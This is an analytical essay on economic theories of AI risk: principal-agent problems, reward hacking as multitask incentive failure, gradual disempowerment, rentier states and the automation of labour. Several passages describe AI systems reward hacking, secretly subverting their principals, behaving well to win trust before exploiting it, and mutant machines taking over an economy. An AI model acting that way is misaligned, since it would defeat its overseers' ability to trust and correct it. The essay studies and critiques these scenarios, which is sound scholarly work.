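About three weeks later, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson 2019) that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists knew about agency. He had raised a similar objection years before, when he argued with Yudkowsky that a sudden AI takeover was inconsistent with the economics of growth.

A principal-agent problem arises when somebody (the principal) relies on somebody else (the agent) who has different interests and knows or does things the principal can't see. Economists call the problem moral hazard if the agent's actions are hidden, as when an unsupervised employee shirks. They call it adverse selection if the agent has hidden information before the two sides agree to terms, as when the seller of a used car knows it is a bad one. Either advantage may let agents earn more than the least they would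 accept for the job. The excess is called an agency rent, or an information rent if it comes from private knowledge.

Suppose a repair is worth 100 to a homeowner and costs the contractor either 10 or 30, with equal probability, but only the contractor knows which. If the homeowner offers 10, the contractor accepts half the time, and the homeowner's expected gain is ½ × 90 = 45. If she offers 30, the contractor always accepts and she gains 70. So she offers 30, and a low-cost contractor makes a profit of 20, called an information rent. If she had known the contractor's cost, she would have gained 80 on average. Not knowing it therefore costs her 10 on average, but she is still much better off than if she had hired nobody.

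If every number in this example doubles, so do the rent and the homeowner's gain. Hanson thought it plausible that AI would work in roughly this way, with more capable systems earning larger rents while people also gained more from them. He argued that Christiano could be right only if the rents and losses grew so much faster than the benefits that people ended up enormously worse off. Hanson knew of no support for this among economists. They had found that agency problems are harder when outcomes are noisy, agents can easily coordinate, or more of what agents do is hidden, but they had not found that these problems are harder when agents are smarter. They usually assumed perfectly rational agents and still found only modest rents.

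Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers. AI might be a special case, but Hanson put the burden of argument on those who thought so. He also noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".

Hanson accused Christiano of overlooking contrary evidence, which would be a more serious fault than a missing citation. This is a different complaint from the one about rediscovery, because a critic can't easily claim both that economists had already reached Christiano's conclusion and that their work contradicts it.

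### What happens to the unmeasured task

The part of agency theory closest to Christiano's first story comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could reward performance. They argued that a bonus for work an employer can measure may draw effort away from work the employer can't, as when teachers teach to the test. This would explain why home improvement contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time.

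In their model, people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and don't mind how they divide it between tasks. Suppose a builder is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. He can spend c hours on careful work, which the homeowner can't measure, and s hours on speeding up the job, which she can. A day's work is worth $100 × √(c × s) to her. With a fixed wage, she can ask him to spend four hours on each and get work worth $100 × √(4 × 4) = $400.

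Now she adds a bonus for speed. Every hour the builder spends on care reduces his bonus, so he puts all his time into speed and perhaps works ten hours instead of eight. The day's work is worth $100 × √(0 × 10), or nothing, even though she paid extra for it and the job was finished on time.

The complete collapse depends on assuming that care is indispensable. If every hour of either kind were worth $50, the bonus would raise the value of the day from $400 to $500 and be worth paying if it cost less than $100. Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that a reward for one task can help another if doing the first makes the second easier. Their result is more specific than the warning that measures go wrong, because an employer can use it to decide what to find out before offering a bonus.

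They also offered remedies. An employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, even to zero. She can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive for the first does no damage. She can also restrict what employees do on the side, and should restrict it most when their main work is hard to measure. Christiano expected people to improve their measures and impose "ad-hoc restrictions", but did not mention rewarding the measured goal less, so his readers miss a remedy that a developer could try.

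Christiano's first story has the same mechanism as Holmstrom and Milgrom's, but he made a further claim about where it leads. Their homeowner knows that care matters, and she will notice when the plaster falls off. Christiano feared that AI would make people so good at producing favourable signs that nobody could tell what was behind them, and that attempts at reform would fail for the same reason.

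### A search of the older work

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson read the principal-agent literature for their paper *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They also consulted economists and asked Christiano whether his story implied very high agency rents.

Christiano said it did not. AI systems might earn ordinary rents and make people richer in absolute terms, just as a rising China makes Americans richer. The danger was that people, who had been "the sole superpower", would now have a competitor made wealthy by those rents and might one day come into conflict with it. Even without conflict, people would have a smaller share of influence over the future.

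If Christiano is right about this, Hanson's objection mostly doesn't apply to his argument. Economists who study agency calculate how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what the agent does with the money. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an employee who spends it on a gun and shoots the employer. But they conceded that Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable, since phrases such as "people really will be getting richer for a while" suggest that things later get worse.

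They also considered the older scenario, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a powerful AI pursues its goal by catastrophic means its designers never thought of. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told them that a model of this would be easy to write. A principal who wants less carbon dioxide might offer a reward for removing it, unaware that an agent could earn the reward with a chemical reaction that also kills everyone. Garrett thought the conclusion followed so directly that economists had little reason to study it.

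The repair example shows what he meant. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the contractor has a shortcut the homeowner has never imagined, which earns him the payment of 30 but does her 1,000 worth of damage. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 1,030 = −40, but she makes the offer anyway because she still expects to gain 70. The result depends on the one-in-ten probability, which no economist can supply. In the usual models, the principal knows every action open to the agent and can decline to hire, so she can't expect to do worse than if she had hired nobody. Economists who find modest losses in such models have therefore assumed that this kind of disaster can't happen.

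Carlier and Davidson looked especially for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They found two papers after what they called extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists. Another economist, Takuro Yamashita, explained that such models could certainly be built but economists had mostly asked other questions. Economists often study firms that exploit their customers' mistakes, but in those models the firm is the principal. This weakens Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents, because those agents' principals are usually perfectly rational too.

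Carlier and Davidson did not describe how they searched, so it is hard to judge how much their failure to find what they were looking for shows. LessWrong's editors made this criticism in their notice recommending the post. But a reader who searched the five reviews Hanson linked to for a fallible principal with a perfectly rational agent also found nothing.

They also cautioned that small changes in assumptions can alter the results of agency models, so a result about salespeople may not hold for software. They added that most economists assume a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had made this his main reply to Hanson, arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI might ignore the court. Carlier and Davidson thought this problem mattered less, because people would stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. This seems optimistic, since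 people may not discover the problem until it is too late, or may find the systems too profitable to give up.

They concluded that existing models give little evidence for or against either scenario, but that economists could usefully build new ones to estimate the rents AI systems might earn. Harder tasks are harder to monitor, which tends to raise rents, but developers can copy an AI cheaply, and competition between the copies would lower rents.

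Hanson was unimpressed and denied having called the economists' work strong evidence against high rents. He repeated that he had only said who bore the burden of argument. People can complain about the assumptions of any theory, he wrote, and real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. If economists had failed to explain many real agency problems because their models left out this unawareness, someone would have had good reason to add it. He concluded that anyone who thinks it matters for AI should either show that AI is a very different case or build the models and contribute them to economics.

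Hanson has a point about confident predictions of disaster, but Christiano claimed only that his stories were more realistic than the usual one. Economists also test their models against employment, insurance and sales, where agents rarely have the means to ruin everybody. Partly on Hanson's advice to look for similarly strange cases in the past, Carlier and Davidson suggested studying bodyguards who assassinate the leaders they protect.

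The discussion also served partly as peer review. Carlier and Davidson had written that agents would inevitably extract rents. Wei Dai, a regular participant in AI safety forums, pointed to a textbook model in which agents extract none. Carlier and Davidson corrected the post and thanked him in a note.

### Open borrowing

Eleven months before Christiano's post, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, had drawn on this work with full credit. It compared the reward that a designer gives an AI to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

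Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield looked for AI counterparts to economists' reasons why contracts are incomplete. Neither people drafting a contract nor people designing a robot can think of every contingency. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them, much as some rewards are useless because nobody knows how to train a system on them. They also applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's result directly, suggesting that designers should reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed than they could, because they can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers.

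"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" also describes where the comparison between human agents and AI fails. A human agent arrives with personal goals, while an AI gets its goals from the designer. The paper argues that a conflict of interest still arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted. It acknowledges that economists' accounts of bargaining apply less well to AI, since designers do not negotiate with a machine over its reward.

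Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took their main proposal from legal scholars and sociologists. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom supply the missing term, and the worker expects to be blamed or billed for breaking the vase. They thought AI systems would similarly need to predict what a community would condemn. They did not want designers to build in a fixed list of values, because a vase may be sacred in one place and unimportant in another, where the boxes hold urgent medical supplies.

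A reader of their paper can follow its references to Holmstrom and Milgrom, and to the legal scholars who had persuaded economists that contracts depend on institutions. Christiano could easily have followed them too, since Hadfield-Menell listed OpenAI among his affiliations and the paper cites work on human feedback with Christiano as lead author. The charge of careless omission is therefore fair, though mild, because his blog post disclaimed any novelty.

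### Contracts for AI agents

Researchers who apply contract theory to AI agents mostly say where the theory comes from. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) credits economics, law and political science. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), on AI personal assistants that work for somebody over many weeks, credits earlier results on hidden effort and multiple tasks. It adds that a contract provides an incentive only if the agent's behaviour responds to it, a condition that economists can usually take for granted. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as "mostly a conceptual framework" and develops a method that developers can run.

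Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, write that their central insight "is not new in economics" and name Holmstrom and Milgrom as its source. Their own contribution relies on a difference between AI and employees. A developer can often inspect a reward model, calculate how much each quality of an answer affects the score, and so predict which qualities the AI will neglect.

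In their model, w is how much a quality matters to the designer, r is the reward for it, and λ is how far the reward, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the AI. The AI gives a measured quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one the weight (1 − λ)w. If two qualities each have w = 1, only one is measured, with r = 2, and λ is ½, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the AI divides ten units of effort nine to one, while the designer would want an even split. Total quality is then √9 + √1 = 4, which is 11 per cent less than the 2√5 ≈ 4.47 that an even split would give.

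Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools, because the number of qualities to check increases faster than anyone's ability to check them. This doesn't follow from their model alone. If only one quality in 100 is measured and everything else is unchanged, the loss is only about 2 per cent, because a single quality with a moderate reward draws little effort from the other 99. Raising that reward from 2 to 100 would increase the loss to about 80 per cent. The loss therefore depends largely on how heavily developers reward the things they can measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom advised employers to limit such rewards.

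In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explicitly accuse AI safety researchers of renaming concepts from economics. These researchers use "covert subversion" for a model that secretly works against its principal now, and "deferred subversion" for one that behaves well to win trust and exploit it later. Rauba and colleagues call both terms "unnecessary" because economists already have the terms moral hazard and adverse selection.

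They are largely right about covert subversion, which is a kind of hidden action. Adverse selection is a poor substitute for the other term because it leaves out the period of good behaviour, which a tester needs to know about. The economist Joel Sobel came much closer in 1985 with a model of an enemy who tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile. Rauba and colleagues concede that moral hazard and adverse selection are harder to distinguish for AI, since it is hard to say when a model enters into a contract.

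Economists also doubt that relabelling old models is enough. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. An employer who rewarded a programmer for careless work would expect more careless work, but probably not advice to have someone killed.

This newer work makes it harder to accuse AI safety researchers in general of hiding their debt to agency theory, but it does not settle the argument between Hanson and Christiano. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) allows the agent to misunderstand the world while the principal knows the truth, which is the reverse of what Carlier and Davidson had been looking for.

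The economic model most like Christiano's second story comes from outside agency theory. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023), who combined a model of markets with evolutionary game theory. Machines in their economy can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are mutants that copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot always tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, the machines produce only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

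## Gradual disempowerment and the political economy of automation

In Ely and Szentes's model, the machines ruin people without planning to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about society as a whole, in words instead of equations. Gradual disempowerment is their name for a process in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. The six coauthors include David Krueger, who had complained on LessWrong about the word "accident", and the computer scientist David Duvenaud. They posted a long version in January 2025 and published an 11-page version that July at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

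The argument has six steps. Governments, markets and other large systems serve human wants fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees they will continue to. People keep these systems serving those wants partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human work and thought. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI will also be better than people at producing whatever a system already rewards, including harmful things such as games that players find hard to stop playing. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying for laws that raise its profits. People may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

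The gradual disempowerment argument rests mostly on the influence people have without trying. A government that ruins its farmers will soon have trouble feeding its army, whatever its leaders think of farmers. Kulveit and colleagues believe people overlook this influence because no society has ever done without human labour.

They reason about culture in the same way. In the past, a belief that made its followers stop working tended to die out, because the groups that held it grew poor. If AI did the work, such a belief could spread as widely as anything else that holds people's attention. Nobody has to want this outcome. *Position* predicts in its lay summary that decision-makers at every level will feel pressure to use fewer people, and that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This is a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because one manager behaving differently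 would hardly change the outcome.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

The argument is most specific about the state. A government funded by income tax has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Suppose it takes 30 per cent of wages and cares only about revenue. If a school place costs 10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 60,000, the government gets back 18,000, so it funds the place. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to 20,000, the government gets back only 6,000 and doesn't fund it. Real governments have other motives for funding schools, but they would lose this one. According to the lay summary, states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

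Rulers also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to obey. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, which a crowd was defending. The officers held back, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would not need its officers' cooperation to attack a crowd.

The third dependence is on people who write and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI did most of the work of carrying out the law. A citizen who wanted to challenge a decision might then need another AI system just to understand it. Tom Davidson, who had helped to survey the principal-agent literature, quotes the passage in his online critique, *Thoughts on Gradual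 Disempowerment*.

The point about taxes is fairly weak alone, because voters can remove a government that neglects schools. It becomes more worrying if that government no longer has to fear that its own forces will disobey, since its leaders could then ignore an election they had lost.

### Kings who needed money

The January version credits Charles Tilly, an American sociologist and historian, for much of its reasoning about states. Tilly argued, most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), that European rulers, whose early methods resembled a protection racket, ended up with parliaments because of war. Kings needed men, food and money for their armies. The people who had these things could hide them, run away or revolt, so kings often found it easier to bargain. They gave parliaments a say over taxes, and later governments that wanted mass armies gave more people pensions,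 schooling and the vote.

Some subjects got a better bargain than others. Dutch rulers depended on rich merchants who could move their capital, so they had to treat them with respect. The Russian tsars ruled a country with few large towns, and they let landlords force grain and recruits out of the peasants, who got very little in return. Both sets of rulers needed their subjects, but the Dutch merchants did better because they could withhold what their rulers wanted.

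Tilly's comparison suggests that human labour has protected people only where they could refuse to supply it. This is a difficulty for Kulveit and colleagues, who emphasise whether a system needs people, because a slave plantation depends completely on workers who are not free to refuse. The right to strike or emigrate may therefore matter as much as having a job. People might also lose much of their influence well before AI can do everything, because software that can replace strikers for a month already weakens a strike.

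Tilly also considered rulers who did not need such bargains. In a 1985 essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, he pointed out that many newer states got their weapons and training from abroad, in return for commodities or an alliance. Their armies never had to bargain with civilians for supplies, and so grew stronger than any other organization in the country. This is very close to the argument about taxes and soldiers, with a foreign patron in the place of AI, and Tilly made it 40 years earlier.

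Kulveit and colleagues had other good sources for their account of the state. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that rulers try to raise as much revenue as they can, but their subjects' bargaining power limits them. She called most taxpaying "quasi-voluntary". People pay if they think the ruler is keeping his side of the deal and their neighbours are paying too, although the state still punishes those who cheat. Michael Lipsky, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), showed that teachers, police officers and welfare workers use so much discretion that in practice they make policy. A caseworker who thinks a rule is cruel can often find a way round it, whereas software will apply the rule as written unless it is programmed not to.

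The January version cites all of these authors, so the charge of missing attribution fails for the part of the argument that draws most on social science.

### States that live on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, credits Hossein Mahdavy with giving the term its modern meaning in 1970. Chatham House's *The Resource Curse Revisited* (2015) traces the worry behind the term to the fourteenth century, when the Arab philosopher Ibn Khaldun described a stage in the life of a state marked by waste and squandering. Paul Stevens, the economist who wrote that review, believes he was the first to use the phrase "the curse of oil", under a pseudonym in a Beirut trade magazine in 1975, but he has since lost the reference.

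Kulveit and colleagues take the theory of the rentier state from Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, whose book *The Rentier State* came out in 1987. According to Ross, Beblawi defined a rentier state as one where foreigners pay the rents, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people help produce it. AI fits this definition only in part. Few people work at the leading AI companies, but the American ones sell a great deal to other Americans, and their income reaches the government only if the government taxes it. Unlike rulers who own an oilfield outright, a state that taxes companies has to deal with their owners, who can threaten to leave or fund an election campaign.

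Political scientists have also argued for a quarter of a century about how oil affects politics. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner summarize the usual claims that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, have a weak bureaucracy, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly. They trace much of this work to a 2001 article by Michael Ross, which has almost 4,000 citations.

Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. It found that reliance on oil and mineral exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, religion and the earlier score. The estimated loss was about 1.5 points for a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil states could keep taxes low and hand out benefits, they could spend more on repression, and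 their people moved less into the kinds of education and work that tend to produce demands for a say in government. The first two correspond to Kulveit and colleagues' points about taxes and soldiers.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that Ross had mostly compared different countries over a fairly short period. Oil states might be undemocratic for some lasting reason that predated the oil, such as weak courts or a history of conquest. Haber and Menaldo assembled data on 168 countries, in some cases going back to 1800, and asked whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on its resources. They also compared resource-rich countries with neighbours without such wealth. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and many of their tests suggested that resources had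 helped democracy.

The measured effect of oil on democracy can depend on the method of comparison. Suppose an oil state scored 3 for democracy in both 1950 and 2000, while its neighbour without oil rose from 3 to 7. The oil state is 4 points behind its neighbour in 2000 but unchanged from its own past. If the neighbour shows what would have happened without oil, then oil kept the country's score 4 points lower than it would otherwise have been. But if only the neighbour had strong courts, their scores might have diverged even without oil.

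Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies had kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry and prices soared. Andersen and Ross argued that oil could hardly have propped up dictators who weren't receiving the money, and the harmful effect reappeared when they looked separately at the years after the 1970s. Menaldo was not persuaded, and *The Resource Curse Puzzle Across Four Waves of Work* (Gochberg and Menaldo, 2016) reports arguments that resource wealth can help build up both industry and the state's abilities.

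Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an illustration without weighing this dispute, so they miss some useful predictions. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who gets the money, and a country whose AI companies keep their profits would not behave like an oil state until its government took a large share. The evidence also comes mainly from dictatorships that survived. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and oil research is more informative about a state where citizens never had much power than about one where they would have to lose it. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela is a better case for pessimists to study, because it had been a democracy since 1958 and became a dictatorship some 50 years later while dependent on oil.

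### The intelligence curse

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its whole argument on an analogy with oil. Luke Drago posted the central essay in early January 2025, a few weeks before Kulveit and colleagues posted theirs. Drago's essay starts from Rudolf Laine's observation that the interests of states and people have been unusually close since the industrial revolution, because a strong state needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. It argues that once AI can do the work, governments and companies will have no economic reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, openly acknowledging that the idea comes from the resource curse.

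Drago imagines a company that hires thousands of junior analysts each year to do routine work and train as future managers. In the 2010s it bought laptops, which made the analysts more productive but were useless without them. In 2030 it can buy an AI agent that does an analyst's job slightly better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. Any company that keeps its analysts will lose business to those that don't. Drago thinks this makes AI more like oil than like a laptop, since a buyer knows what it will do and doesn't need talented people to use it.

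He also suggests testing his argument by watching whether governments come to depend on corporate taxes as oil states depend on oil, which would show that the resource curse had set in. In 2022 these taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5 per cent in the United States. The test is a good one, but this share could also rise because a government had decided to tax AI companies and spend the money on its citizens.

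The evidence about oil states is more mixed. Drago's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion and where almost three-quarters of the people live on less than $2.15 a day. But these minerals are still in the ground and earn the government nothing, so they can't explain why it takes no interest in its taxpayers. In the passage Drago quotes, the World Bank blames war, instability and authoritarian rule.

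A better comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago quotes at length. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler throughout that period. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Oil revenue alone can't account for the difference.

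Eibl and Hertog attribute this generosity to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's rulers, for example, faced a left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win people over. Eibl and Hertog tested the idea on other countries and found that rulers with oil became more generous if a movement threatened to overthrow them. Drago acknowledges that autocrats have no reason to care about people who can't credibly threaten their power. But this changes the argument, because a government's source of revenue then matters less than whether its citizens can threaten it, and automated police would endanger citizens more than a change in the tax base would.

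### The token tax

In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez move from the comparison with oil to a specific policy. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, and the three propose that governments add a tax to that price. The seller would owe the tax to the country where the customer lived, so countries without AI companies of their own would also benefit.

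They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show why governments might need the money. The largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε describes how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is ½ and α is 0.4, the government can raise at most 46 per cent of national income in this way. If α rises to 0.9, the maximum falls below 10 per cent.

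The treatment of oil states is much less careful. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil, then write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". Poverty has been widespread in Venezuela in recent years, but the claim is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries, and their governments provide free schooling and health care. Some of their citizens are poor, and many of the foreigners who work there are poorer still, but neither country has mass destitution. Eibl and Hertog even use Oman as their example of generous welfare.

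Their sources do not support the passage either. They cite a dictionary of business and management in the Middle East and North Africa for rentier states. They cite two works by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for the resource curse, but neither is a study of it. *Reversal of Fortune* (2002) argues that the places that were richest in 1500 tended to become relatively poor after Europeans colonized them, because the colonists set up institutions there to extract wealth. The other work is a survey of how institutions affect growth. The paper's references include none of the political scientists who argued over the resource curse.

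The citation of Giddens has a similar problem. Irwin and colleagues cite him for the claim that governments respond to people because people are the main drivers of economic and social progress, but his theory was about how people reproduce structures by acting within them. They later call Norway a rentier state, which makes the remark about abject poverty look even stranger.

Drago had listed Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as rentier states and written of "abject poverty". Irwin and colleagues don't cite him or Laine, though they credit Kulveit and colleagues for the larger argument. The similarity is too slight to show where their passage came from.

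The mistake matters because it leads to the wrong prediction. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies mostly live comfortably but have very little say in how they are governed. If AI had the same effect, people might lose their political influence without losing their income, which fits gradual disempowerment better than mass destitution does. A government that measured only poverty would not notice the change.

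The error also hides a difficulty with the proposal. Irwin and colleagues fear that states will lose interest in their citizens once most revenue comes from taxing AI, but the token tax they propose would also raise revenue from AI. A partial answer, which they don't give, is that the tax would fall on the final consumer, so a government that relied on it would still want people to have money to spend. But taxing only final consumers means exempting AI that businesses buy for their own use, so a company that replaced its analysts with AI would pay no token tax on that AI.

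### Machines that do all the work

Economists were thinking about the complete replacement of labour two centuries ago. David Ricardo at first assumed that machines benefited everyone, but changed his mind in the 1821 edition of his *Principles*. He wrote to a fellow economist that June that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour", and nobody could consume anything without owning or hiring a machine. The economist Wassily Leontief made the same point in 1983 by comparing workers to farm horses, which tractors had first made less important and then eliminated.

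In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that employers bought machines partly to save money and partly as weapons against workers. He claimed that one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to defeat workers' revolts. In his account, displaced workers formed an "industrial reserve army" whose competition for jobs held down everyone else's wages. In notebooks from 1857–58, he imagined production so automatic that the worker only watched over it.

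Marx wrote about the same subject as Kulveit and colleagues but reached a different conclusion, so it would be wrong to say that he had already made their argument. He believed that profit ultimately came from human labour, and that capitalists who automated everything would therefore destroy the source of their own wealth. He also expected workers brought together in factories to learn to organize. In the argument for gradual disempowerment, companies grow richer without workers, and people who have lost their jobs have no workplace in which to organize.

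Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have the most useful modern account. In articles published in 2018 and 2019, they treated production as a list of tasks, some of which machines can do. In a simplified version, people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks and earn 60 per cent of all income. If machines take over 10 of those 60 tasks, the workers' share falls to 50 per cent. Total wages still rise if the machines increase total income by more than a fifth, but fall by about 8 per cent if they increase it by only a tenth. Workers therefore lose most from mediocre machines, which replace people but raise total income only a little.

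Workers recover when the economy creates new tasks that only people can do. With 25 such tasks in the example, people would do 75 out of 125 and their share would be back at 60 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Over the next 30 years the figures were 0.70 and 0.35, so new tasks offset only half of the loss.

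This means that for Kulveit and colleagues to be right, AI must take the new tasks as well as the old ones. People could still find work after that, but nobody would pay them more than the cost of the AI that could replace them, which in Drago's example is $10,000 a year and falling. The creation of new tasks for people should also slow down and then stop, and economists could measure that slowdown long before the process ends.

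### Who is missing from the references

The January version has a related-work section on economics, history and sociology, and it cites Giddens as well as the writers on states. It also draws on work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz about AI, inequality and unemployment. But it is wrong about one AI safety source, Christiano's 2019 post, which it cites as a case against sudden disempowerment even though the post's second story ends in sudden disempowerment.

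Its reference list does not include Marx, Karl Polanyi, Jacques Ellul, Langdon Winner, Perrow, Young or Acemoglu. Some of these omissions hardly affect the argument. Perrow explained why complicated systems fail, but in the paper's scenario everything may work as intended. Young's work would have helped with the question of who ought to act, which the argument mostly leaves aside. Ellul and Winner deserved a mention because they wrote about technology that people no longer direct, but neither had a theory of what happens to tax revenue. Citing Marx would have made clear that not everybody loses when machines replace workers, a point that critics soon raised.

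Polanyi's absence is more serious. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he described how the spread of markets in nineteenth-century Britain provoked a reaction, as people of very different politics demanded factory laws, trade unions and public health measures. This is the best-known historical argument that societies can protect themselves from economic pressure. Kulveit and colleagues claim that such protection will fail, so they needed to address his argument. They could have answered that the factory laws depended partly on workers whose labour the country needed. Many supporters of those laws were not workers, though, and it is unclear how much these supporters could have achieved without the workers.

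The most serious omission is Acemoglu's work. Korinek and Stiglitz cover some of the same economics, so a reader can manage without his model of tasks. But his book with Robinson, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), is about why rich elites ever let the poor vote. They argued that an elite which fears revolution can promise to share its wealth, but nobody will believe a promise it can break once the threat has passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable. If automated police removed the threat of revolution, the elite would have no such reason to extend the vote. It might still hesitate to take the vote away, because a coup is expensive and may fail. Acemoglu and Robinson worked out when an elite would attempt a coup, and their answer would have been useful in an argument about the gradual decline of democracy.

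These omissions are all failures to use relevant work, but only a few are also failures to credit it. A reader who followed the citations to Tilly and Levi would soon find most of the omitted work.

### Would people keep the money?

Davidson grants that AI would end wages but denies that people would therefore lose economic power. All income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and they could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. A small number of people would probably become extremely powerful, which Davidson regards as a real danger but a different one from all humans losing power. He guessed that, if researchers had learned to align AI, this was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

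Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, which people in Britain and America tend to forget because their property rights have been stable for so long. Davidson answered that people already depend entirely on the state to protect their property, so he couldn't see why they would depend on it more. One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a better reply. Somebody who loses their savings today can earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve, and without wages everybody would be in the pensioner's position.

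The same co-author pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, no matter how good their advice was. A commenter objected that the law would restrict AI systems at least as much. The rule therefore helps explain Davidson's conclusion that wealth might become concentrated among a few humans.

Davidson also asked how the leaders of the great powers and the AI companies could lose control if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit doubted that these leaders are in control now. He gave the example of the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name, as its predecessors have since the thirteenth century, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. Kulveit expected a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge to approve whatever it did. If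 it served the president personally, the country would be on the way to dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Duvenaud used a similar example in an interview with Robert Wiblin, asking how kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre".

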